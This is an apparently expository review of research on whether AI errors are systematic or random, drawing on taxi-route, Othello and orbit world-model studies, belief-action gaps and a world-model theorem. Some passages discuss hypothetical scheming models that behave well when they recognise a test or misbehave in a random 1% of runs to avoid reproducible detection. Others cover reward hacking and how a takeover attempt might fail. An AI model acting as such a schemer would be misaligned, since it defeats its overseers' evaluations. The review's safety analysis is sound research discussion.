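If a model's errors are random, ensembling can reduce them. This means asking the model the same question several times and combining the answers. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of answers in a group, and bias stayed the same.

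For the model that answers A 70% of the time, averaging eight answers cuts the variance from 0.48 to 0.06 and leaves bias² at 0.12, so its error-incoherence falls from 0.8 to 0.33. Picking the most common of the eight answers will nearly always give A. For the model that always answers B, the error stays the same no matter how many answers are averaged.

Ensembling would also help against the model that secretly picks B in a random 1% of runs, as long as nobody acts on an answer before the vote, but not against a model that picks B every time it sees a certain question. Tan and colleagues found that a method which looks for disagreement between attempts detected a model's repeated mistakes about as badly as guessing, and sometimes worse. Checking against a different model can help. Of the questions on which one Qwen model made the same mistake every time, a larger Llama model consistently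 made that mistake on only 9.6%. However, other research has found that larger models increasingly make the same errors as each other, even when they come from different companies, so a second model may become less useful as a check.

Averaging is also harder for actions than for answers. A hospital agent can draft a drug order 32 times and send the version that most drafts agree on, but it can't average orders it has already sent. Hägele and colleagues give this as a reason to expect scatter to build up over long tasks, since an agent often can't undo a step and try it again.

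### Does scatter make a model less dangerous?

Robert M's main objection is that the paper gives "incoherence" a narrow technical meaning, then draws conclusions about AI risk that only the ordinary meaning would support. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever fails. He asks why a high incoherence score should reassure him that the model won't coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests.

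Sohl-Dickstein would much rather have a model whose errors are mostly random than one whose errors are mostly systematic, because he expects that any wrong goal the first pursued would keep changing. A commenter argued that a very capable planner with the wrong goal would know the best way to reach it and would normally have no reason to vary its behaviour. If it drew a new goal at random each day, it would keep undoing its own work. So mostly random errors in a capable model are some evidence that it isn't such a planner.

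This seems right as an inference about errors that testers have seen, but a planner of that kind may make no revealing errors in the tests. On a chemistry exam, a model scheming against its makers would try to answer correctly, just as an honest model would, and the two would make the same sorts of mistakes. Robert M objects that the paper rules out such deceptive schemers by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, because a schemer consistently brings about an outcome that nobody asked for, and the method would count that as bias.

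That is true of a schemer that testers catch on the same questions every time, but not of one that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. A schemer that acts in a random 1% of runs scores 0.99, and it might have a reason to act that way, since testers find it hard to investigate a failure they can't reproduce. Another commenter pointed out that random behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses each move a third of the time. If an answer key listed "rock" as the correct move, the player would get the same score as the model in the table with three votes for each option. The objection is weaker when the score depends on who wins and not on which move the player chose.

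Hägele and colleagues make an important exception for badly chosen rewards. They divide bias into two parts, the gap between a model's average behaviour and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Better training can shrink variance and the first gap, but not the second. They believe the rewards in their own tasks were sound, but worry that where a reward is badly chosen, most of a very capable model's remaining error would be systematic. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

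### The argument from "measure zero"

The researchers also give a theoretical reason to expect random errors. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning each state leads to the next according to fixed rules or probabilities. They write that among all possible dynamical systems, those that act as optimizers of a fixed goal have "measure zero", so a system chosen at random would have zero probability of being one.

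Robert M answered by quoting Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that can write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, but language models do both. Developers train systems hard towards useful behaviour rather than picking them at random, and useful behaviour increasingly includes completing long and difficult tasks.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that this "is the point", because developers have to work for every interesting property they want a system to have. He added that companies try to reduce the total number of errors but make no meaningful effort to control how the remaining errors divide into bias and variance. A perfectly trained model would pursue exactly the goal it was trained on, without error, so the dispute is about how imperfectly trained models fall short.

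Put this way, the argument is hard to disagree with, but it no longer gives a reason to expect random errors over systematic ones, because systems that pursue exactly the intended goal are also a tiny fraction of possible systems. Counting possible systems therefore can't settle whether training makes a system pursue some goal consistently before it makes that goal the right one. Answering that question requires experiments like the one with the bowl.

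### What the researchers changed

Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post that accompanied the paper, calling parts of it sloppy and saying the team had written it much more hastily than the paper. Another researcher on the team said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, but they eventually chose "error-incoherence". The conference listing for the paper still uses "incoherence".

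The revised post clarifies that the measure concerns whether errors are systematic or random, not how often they happen. A heading that once read "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" now says that scale does not imply that *errors* will be more coherent. The post calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures and describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. A new paragraph on limitations explains that bias and variance need a well-defined target, such as an answer key or a set of software tests, so the method reveals little about open-ended or hidden goals.

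Hägele and colleagues did not withdraw their forecast of industrial accidents. The finding about length gives that forecast some support on tasks like the ones they tested, but the findings about size give it much less.

### Newer models

Later studies have tested newer models for consistency, but with different measures. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the old data and also put 175 questions to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They argue that even a coherent model may vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference between the options. (Either could explain some of Sonnet 4's switching on the question about being disconnected.) They therefore chose short, clear questions that had an obvious answer or high stakes, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers.

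The models answered each question 20 times, and another model sorted the replies into positions, treating two as different if no single agent could sincerely hold both. On average, the models took the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 replies took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

The researchers deliberately made this test easy to pass, so that a model would fail only if it blatantly contradicted itself. They say that passing does not prove a model is coherent. They also switched off the separate reasoning stage in most of the models that have one, and kept it short in the rest. The test therefore leaves out long reasoning, where Hägele and colleagues found the most scatter.

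Models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned were far less consistent. Safety researchers often make such models, as stand-ins for dangerous AI, by giving an ordinary model extra training on a narrow bad habit. One of them, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times who it was. This inconsistency is reassuring only if it comes from misalignment itself, and it may come from the narrow training instead. When the researchers mixed harmless examples into the training of two politically slanted models, those models became as consistent as ordinary ones. The two most inconsistent models had also become worse at simple mathematics. A model that became misaligned in some other way might not have these defects.

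*Latent Coherence* (2026) comes closer to the original division into noise and steady error, but applies it to beliefs. It tests whether a model's probabilities obey the law of total probability. For example, the chance that a match goes ahead must equal the chance of rain times the chance that it goes ahead in rain, plus the chance of no rain times the chance that it goes ahead without rain. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with direct answers that differed from the figures implied by their other answers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively.

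The study also separates contradictions that come and go from those that persist. A DeepSeek model had the second-lowest noise of the seven models, but 44% of the variance in its contradictions was persistent, the largest share of any model. Most of that variance was therefore noise in every model, which fits the hot-mess picture. The DeepSeek result also shows that a model can give steady answers and still have beliefs that persistently contradict each other.

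## A model that gives good directions from a false map of Manhattan

Some contradictions in a model's world model appear only when someone compares its answers to different questions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests for such contradictions and applies them to a model that gives directions in Manhattan.

The researchers started with public records of where taxis picked up and dropped off passengers. Using a map with 4,580 intersections, they turned these rides into lines of text, each giving a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They then trained transformers to predict the next direction, without showing them the map.

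One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes. Another learned from 31 million near-shortest routes, which imitate the effect of traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks through the streets. On journeys not in the training data, the models gave legal routes 96% to 99% of the time. The shortest-route model found the shortest route in 97% of cases.

### Two routes to the same corner

The usual check on such a model is whether its next turn is legal, and all three models almost always passed. But a program can pass this check without any information about its surroundings. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with seven very tall columns, in which play continues until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

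The paper's own tests cover sequences of several turns. In a simple example, a town has three junctions, A, B and C, in a row from west to east along a two-way street, and a car starts at A.

The *compression* test checks whether two routes to the same junction lead to the same predictions. "East" takes the car to B, and so does "east, east, west". From B, the car can go east or west. Suppose a model predicts both turns after the short route but only "west" after the long one. Every turn it predicts is legal, but it treats B as two different places.

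The *distinction* test checks whether a model makes different predictions after routes that end at different junctions. "East" ends at B, while "east, west" ends back at A. The car can go east from either junction, so the next turn alone doesn't distinguish them. But it can go east twice only from A, because from B it would run off the end of the street. A model that allows "east, east" after both routes fails to distinguish A from B.

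The distinction test produces two scores. Recall is the share of these telltale continuations that the model allows from the right junction and rejects from the other. Precision is the share that the model gets right among the continuations it allows from only one of the two junctions.

| Model's training data | Legal next turn | Location readable inside the model | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
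|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Near-shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The second column of scores comes from a probe, a simple formula that estimates the car's location from the numbers inside the network. Its estimates were usually right, even for the models that did worst on the new tests. So a network can contain the right location without using it consistently.

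The compression test is strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one route, and the model failed on that pair of routes if any continuation included a turn it gave less than a 1% chance after the other route. A score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that half the model's map is wrong. But the random-walk model scored 100% when the researchers looked only one turn ahead, so its contradictions were real and appeared further along the route.

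### Streets that cannot exist

The researchers also drew the map implied by each model's directions, using routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections. To be fair to the model, they used real streets wherever a route was legal. When a route required a street that doesn't exist, they added the false street that best fit the turns that followed.

The random-walk model's map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To test whether a few mistakes in the model's routes could explain this, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate. The map built from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

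The picture shows what the streets would have to look like for the model's directions to be right, and no possible city could have such streets. The network itself need not contain a drawing like this.

The researchers chose the start and end points of the 6,400 journeys at random, rather than from the kinds of trips in the training data. On these journeys, the share of legal routes also fell, from over 95% in the earlier tests to between 65% and 80%.

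### What a detour does

Vafa and colleagues then forced the models off course. At every turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's direction with another legal one from which the car could still reach its destination. The table gives the share of journeys that the models completed legally.

| Model's training data | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
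| Shortest routes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Near-shortest routes | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged just under 40 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of journeys that long would include at least one. About a third of the shortest-route model's journeys failed. This rough calculation suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a journey fail.

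The random-walk model complicates any simple conclusion. Its map was full of impossible streets, yet it handled far more disruption than a real driver would ever meet. This is probably because its training journeys wandered all over the city, so a wrong turn left it in a familiar kind of situation. The other models were trained only on good routes.

Changing what a model has to predict may also help. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several steps at once. On small street maps, this made the model's internal states more similar when two routes had the same goal and the same next position. Their similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.32, where 1 means the states point in the same direction.

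It also made the model more likely to produce streets that don't exist. If the training routes are A to C to E and B to D to E, a model trained to predict two steps ahead learns that C and D both lead to E, and starts to favour going from A to D, which no training route does. Zhong and colleagues added a penalty that ties each prediction to the states along the real route. This raised the similarity to 0.38, and they report that it also made models more robust on the Manhattan data.

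### The board inside an Othello player

Before the taxi study, the best-known evidence for world models inside such networks came from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. In 2023, Li, Hopkins and colleagues described transformers trained only on lists of moves. The networks nearly always chose legal moves, and a probe could read the position of the discs from their internal activations.

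Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on two of these networks. The one trained on artificially generated games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both parts of the distinction test. When the researchers replaced half of its moves with other legal ones, it still completed 99% of its games legally. These results are strong evidence that a network can build an integrated model of a small world without anyone describing that world to it.

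The other network, trained on championship games, scored 0.00 on compression. With a 10% chance of a forced move, only 5% of its games remained legal. Expert games cover only a small part of what the rules allow, much as the shortest routes cover only a small part of what a driver could do.

Later tests were less encouraging. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave Othello networks a little extra training (fine-tuning) to output the whole board. The predicted boards often had discs in the wrong places but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to recover only as much of the board as they needed for the next move.

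An incomplete representation of an Othello board can still be useful. After the same fine-tuning, a transformer previously trained on Othello correctly identified which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without that training.

### Good orbits and bad forces

The 2025 study was mainly about planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit, an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the shape with a law of gravity that also answers many other questions:

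*F = G m₁m₂ / r²*

Here *F* is the force between two bodies, *m₁* and *m₂* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer that had learned to predict orbits would apply Newton's law to a new task.

Researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then fine-tuned it on 100 small sets of examples in which the right output depended only on quantities that matter in Newton's physics, such as a planet's position and velocity. If the model already relied on those quantities, it should have given similar outputs for planets in similar states. Instead, it often gave different outputs for similar states and similar outputs for very different ones.

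The researchers next fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They repeated this with 10,000 simulated systems and used software to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. Five samples of the predictions produced five different formulas, all nonsense. One was *F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))*, which leaves out the distance between the two bodies. When a simple method made the predictions from the true masses, positions and velocities, the same software recovered Newton's law all five times.

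The five formulas don't show that the network contained five laws. All the answers came from one fine-tuned network, and when no neat formula fits, a search for one may give a different result each time. The comparison is also a little unfair, because only the simple method received the planets' masses directly. The force depends on a planet's own mass, which is almost impossible to infer from its orbit. The researchers partly made up for this by supplying two force readings from every test system. The network still did badly on the solar-system test, which avoids this problem because the researchers scaled each planet's largest force to 1.

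*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to the way the network received its data. The 2025 study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network began training with neighbouring bins unrelated to each other. Even after training, it represented a circular orbit as a fuzzy cloud, which made distances hard to work out and forces harder still.

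Liu and colleagues gave their transformers ordinary coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. When a transformer was given 100 past positions, a probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from its activations, but the force less well. When it was given only the last two positions, the reverse was true. The amount of history therefore determined whether the network represented the orbit more as Kepler did, as an ellipse, or as Newton did, through the force.

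Their planets were simpler, since every sun had the same mass and the network never had to infer it. But the result changes what the orbit study can show about incoherence, because a network that fails at a new task may have a coherent world model of a different kind. Kepler's ellipses, for example, are correct and consistent with one another, but they don't describe forces. The taxi models, by contrast, were inconsistent even on the streets they had trained on.

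### From small networks to large language models

The taxi models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and were trained only on directions, so their failures can't show how fragmented a frontier model is. The same tests are harder to run on a large language model, because they compare the model with a complete map, and nothing equivalent exists for everything a language model covers.

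In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. When two different lists of clues leave the same arrangements possible, a model should accept the same further clues after both. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer, but it treated two such lists alike in only 21% of tests. The best of the eight models, from the Qwen family, did so in 53%.

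The orbit researchers tried something similar in 2025 with three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models had to fill in the other 440. The force times the squared distance from the sun stays the same throughout an orbit, so the task needs only simple arithmetic at each point. In the published example, the product is about 0.0212 at both points where a force is shown.

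Most of the models' answers were poor. All three had been trained on a great deal of text about physics, so they probably had trouble recognising where Newton's law applied. That is also a kind of fragmentation, but the test was small, with only five solar systems.

These models are old by late-2026 standards. Newer models did well on the probability tests in *Latent Coherence*. Those tests measure a different kind of consistency, but the results show no sign of anything as bad as the taxi map.

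### One fact in several places

Researchers can also examine a large model's internal activity to check whether different abilities use the same information. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this with several versions of Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of internal activity that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that word, either immediately or later. They could then replace one word's pattern with another's.

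Given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude answers "8". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered "6", although the text named neither animal. On 50 such questions, the swap produced the answer for the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A single swap could also change several answers. Replacing France with China changed the capital, language and continent the model gave. Many abilities relied on the same record, which is the sort of integration the taxi models lacked. Gurnee and colleagues compare this arrangement to a global workspace, a term from a neuroscientific theory that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it at once.

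The integration was incomplete. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked well for countries but badly for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers somewhere else, or the method fails to find them.

Another experiment changed how a model used a fact in some tasks but not in others. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and it named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence hidden in the passage.

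So the model had at least two ways of keeping track of the language, and changing one didn't change the other. Similarly, if a shop keeps its prices both in a central computer and on paper labels, changing only the computer leaves the old prices on the shelves. The experiment shows that the model's two records can disagree, but not that they often do. Without interference, the model both identified the passage as Spanish and continued it in Spanish.

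Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, finds strong evidence for a working memory that many parts of the model share. He had expected something like it, because a fact that many processes use is easier to handle in one standard form. He also expects that a fact with only one use may never enter the shared memory. He warns that the method is approximate and will miss some concepts and report others that aren't there.

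His team tried some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. On some prompts, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the hidden step before it. Those cases are therefore weaker evidence that the model reasons from the hidden step to the answer.

### Off the usual route

The Manhattan results give some support to the view that incoherence makes misalignment less dangerous. A takeover would be an unusual task for almost any AI, and people would keep interfering. An AI whose knowledge of the world resembled the shortest-route model's map might make an excellent plan and fail at the first obstacle.

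How reassuring this is depends on how developers train their systems. The random-walk model had a false map and still found its way around most obstacles. Companies want agents that can recover when a website is down or a colleague changes the plan, so they have good reason to include many such disruptions in training. An agent can also consult a real map or write out its reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed most of the shared workspace, Claude's answers to mathematics problems worsened much less if it could write out the steps. There is also a theorem that sufficiently competent agents must contain a world model, though the taxi models looked competent on a narrow range of tasks without a consistent one.

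The evidence favors the alarming reading, at least for systems with narrow training. Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherence to be obvious at every stage of development, but the taxi models gave almost no sign of it on ordinary journeys. Their next turns were legal, their routes were short, and a probe could usually identify the car's location. If the hospital's purchasing agent has ordered through the same warehouse for a year without a mistake, and then the warehouse floods, the agent's good record is little help in predicting what it will order the next morning.

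Running the same test many times wouldn't help either. In the route tests, the taxi models always chose their most likely direction, so each would repeat the same wrong route on every attempt. Each would therefore have an error-incoherence of 0 by Hägele and colleagues' measure, even though its map is internally inconsistent.

A tester would have to bring the agent to the same situation by different routes. The hospital could report an insulin shortage through the stock records in one trial and through a nurse's message in another, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent places the same order. The hospital could then cancel a delivery halfway through and see what the agent does next.

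## When a model's beliefs and its actions come apart

The taxi models gave good directions from a false map. The reverse can also happen, when a model contains accurate information but doesn't act on it. A poker player may sense that her opponent is bluffing, fold anyway, and later tell a friend that she had no idea. Her belief, her action and her statement all differ, and a language model's can differ in the same way.

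*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared internal beliefs, stated beliefs and actions in three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

### Three games with something hidden

In each game, the model has to infer something it can't see:

- In a *matrix game*, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same moment, and the points depend on both choices. The opponent chooses at random, with odds the model has to work out.
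- In an enlarged version of *Kuhn poker*, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
- In *The Chameleon*, four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word. One of them doesn't know the word and has to blend in.

The researchers read the model's internal beliefs by applying probes to the network's activity just before it chose a move. Probes are simple formulas like the one that located the taxi. The researchers got the stated beliefs by asking the model. The internal beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to read the network in a cruder way.

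A probe might compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. To check, the researchers trained the same kind of formula on the raw record of the matrix game. This formula did little better than chance at identifying the type of opponent Llama faced, so Llama must have done some of the work of identifying it. But the formula estimated the odds of the opponent's moves almost as well as the probe did, because counting past moves is enough for that.

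The internal beliefs were also fragile. When the prompt described two possible types of opponent, each with its own odds of playing A, probes of the larger models identified the right type more than 75% of the time. When each type had different odds in "blue" and "red" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models also updated their beliefs less accurately as a game went on. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds in favour of the second type should be multiplied by 63/28, or 2.25, whether in round 2 or round 12. Sobotka and his colleagues measured how closely the changes in a model's beliefs tracked the correct changes. For internal beliefs, the correlation fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the matrix game, and by the third turn in the other two games. The changes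 also became too small for the new evidence.

### From belief to move

Suppose playing A earns the model 6 points if the opponent plays A and 1 if the opponent plays B, while playing B earns 3 and 4 respectively. If the model assigns a 70% chance to the opponent playing A, then A is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5 points on average and B is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3, so it should play A. A is the better choice at any probability above 50%, so a rough belief is often good enough to choose the right action.

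Llama's beliefs were good enough for it to play much better than it did. It got only 34.4% of the way from random to perfect play. If the stakes were always equal, a player could match that by picking the better move about two times in three. Llama would have won 96.2% of the points it missed if it had always made the best reply to its own internal belief.

The three models would have scored higher in about 95% of games by choosing the best reply to their internal beliefs. This figure includes very small gains, since even a model with a 90% chance of making the better move would have scored slightly higher by always making it. But the conclusion held when the researchers looked only at each model's most likely move, and also when they used stated beliefs instead of internal ones.

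One trivial cause was Llama's bias towards the letter A. When its belief favoured the move labelled A, it often gave that move a probability above 90%, but it was much less decisive when the better move was labelled B.

The researchers also altered the internal beliefs by adding a probe's pattern to the network's activity. In the matrix game, this shifted play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. With gpt-oss in poker, it did so about as often as chance would. Writing the belief into the prompt changed play far more, but did not reliably lead to more points.

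Whether Llama was acting against its beliefs depends on how "belief" is defined. Sobotka and colleagues define a belief as the most accurate information that a simple probe can find. Herrmann and Levinstein's definition excludes information that has no effect on the model's output. The belief in the payoff test may also have been little more than a tally of past moves. Under either definition, Llama had the information to play better and didn't use it.

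A model can also play well without a belief that probes can read. In the hardest version of the opponent test, the probes were least able to identify which type of opponent Llama faced, yet Llama chose the best reply 94% of the time. The researchers suggest that Llama may have chosen its action directly from the record of moves. The prompts told models to answer with a single letter and nothing else, so much of this evidence is about snap judgements.

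### Contradictions in a story

De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, looked for a similar gap in how models read. They used 25 pairs of short stories, most of them written by psychologists to study human readers. The stories in each pair are nearly identical, but one has a sentence that contradicts something earlier, as when Mary, a vegetarian, orders a cheeseburger.

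In all six models, probes applied just after the critical sentence distinguished the coherent and incoherent versions of a story 80% to 96% of the time. The models' own coherence ratings hardly separated them. Qwen2.5 7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 out of 7 and the incoherent ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B separated them best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61. Two small reasoning models still had this problem, and one treated it as odd that a man who goes for walks also does other exercise.

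This comparison favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on labelled examples and pointed them at the right sentence, while the models had to find the contradiction unaided. By the end of the story, the probes' accuracy fell to between 60% and 82%. De Langis and colleagues also warn that the probes may have detected surprise rather than contradiction, since an event such as a vegetarian winning the lottery is surprising but not incoherent. The study gives some evidence that models' internal states contain information missing from their answers, though all six models were small or old by late-2026 standards.

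### A theorem about competent agents

These gaps might suggest that an AI could become a capable strategist while its knowledge stayed in pieces. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that, under certain conditions, it could not. Their theorem covers agents that pursue sequences of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or that choose between several such sequences. It assumes that:

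- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in;
- the agent can eventually get from any state to any other;
- the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes;
- the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances;
- for every goal with up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.

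The agent's choices then contain enough information to estimate every one of those probabilities. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and *P̂* is the estimate, then

*|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )*

For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the largest possible errors are:

| Longest goal (*n*) | Agent nearly as good as the best (*δ* = 0.1) | Agent a tenth as good as the best (*δ* = 0.9) |
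|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

So even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that only looks one step ahead can perform its task perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 tries, then with *n* = 100 and *δ* = 0.1 the error can be as large as 0.0047. The agent might treat the event as impossible, or as almost six times as likely as it really is.

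### Learning about a door from a robot's choices

In the proof, an observer gives the agent a series of either-or choices. Suppose a hospital robot can push a swing door that opens 70% of the time, and the observer wants to find out that figure from the robot's choices alone. The observer tells the robot to push the door ten times. If the robot first turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times. If it first turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times. The observer repeats the instruction for each value of *r* from 0 to 10.

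A perfect robot turns right when *r* is 6, because turning right would succeed 65% of the time and turning left 35%. It turns left when *r* is 7, because left would then succeed 62% of the time and right 38%. From this switch, the observer can calculate that the door opens between 65% and 74% of the time, without seeing the door or looking inside the robot. With 100 pushes and a switch at 70, the range narrows to between 69.4% and 70.4%. The bound also depends on *δ*, because an imperfect robot may switch a little early or late.

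Richens and colleagues tried a version of this on agents they had trained in a random environment with 20 states. Every agent failed some goals completely, which breaks the last assumption, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can't fully see. The extended theorem requires the agent's chance of success to be more than half the best possible. A robot that chose between left and right by tossing a coin would always reach half, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

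The goals must also concern the real state of the environment. An agent whose goals concern only what it observes can act perfectly without knowing that state. For example, an agent whose goal is for the stock records to show no shortages may need a good model of the records but not of what is on the shelves.

### One domain or several

Accuracy limits incoherence. If two estimates of the same probability are each within 0.07 of the truth, they differ by at most 0.14. So where the theorem applies, an agent can't reliably achieve long and varied goals in a domain if its model of that domain is badly fragmented. The findings about Llama are consistent with this, because the theorem implies that knowledge is necessary for competence but not sufficient. The false street map is also consistent with it, since the taxi models had only a narrow range of goals.

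A takeover would break several of the theorem's assumptions. An AI that people have permanently shut down can't return to its earlier state, and people who discover a plot change how they behave. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that an AI would need an integrated world model to take over. But Richens and colleagues expect realistic environments to demand more of an agent, and planning against people who adapt presumably requires at least as much knowledge as pushing a door.

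The theorem does allow fragmentation *across* domains. The hospital robot could know every door in the building but have no idea how the porters would react if it blocked one. A purchasing agent could understand suppliers very well but have contradictory beliefs about computer security. To take over, it would have to combine several kinds of knowledge, and its plan could fail where they conflicted. For example, it might assume when reasoning about the computer system that nobody reads the logs at night, but believe when reasoning about the staff that a night shift reads them.

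This is a reason to worry less about systems with narrow skills, but it's unlikely to last. Companies want agents that can run whole projects, which involve suppliers, software, money and colleagues all at once. To do this work well, an agent would need a model that was consistent across all of them.

### Whether training closes the gap

Letting a model reason before it acts seems to make its actions fit its beliefs better. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, put gpt-oss-20b in a small maze with a key and a locked door. They estimated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given the model's decoded beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model moved immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. A probe identified the model's exact square 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and only 13.1% after it, so the model's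 beliefs had not become sharper.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Okcu and colleagues had to infer what the model valued from its moves. Their formula predicted only 29.2% of moves without reasoning and 45.2% with it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some failures were clear without the formula, including three in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

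Newer models do better at the simplest games. For GPT-5.4 mini, the best reply to its own stated belief would have earned a higher payoff than the move it chose in only 8.5% of matrix games with two moves, but in 28.1% of those with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, mostly lost the preference for certain letters, and their beliefs deteriorated more slowly.

Over long tasks, the gap between a model's beliefs and its actions can still be large. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, from noisy weekly reports, and explain each order in writing. Each model named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week.

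The four models' results were much further apart, ranging from 0.62 down to −0.23 on a scale where 0 is a simple ordering rule that ignores every warning sign and 1 is a statistical planner that gets the same reports as the models. Two of the models did worse than the simple rule, although they named problems slightly faster than the other two and ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly. They seem to have paid too much for protection against shortages.

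Some of this comes from missing information rather than a failure to act on beliefs. The planner knew the true odds of each problem starting and ending, while the models had only a description in words. A manager who knows that the port is congested, but not how long congestion usually lasts, may order badly without ignoring anything they believe.

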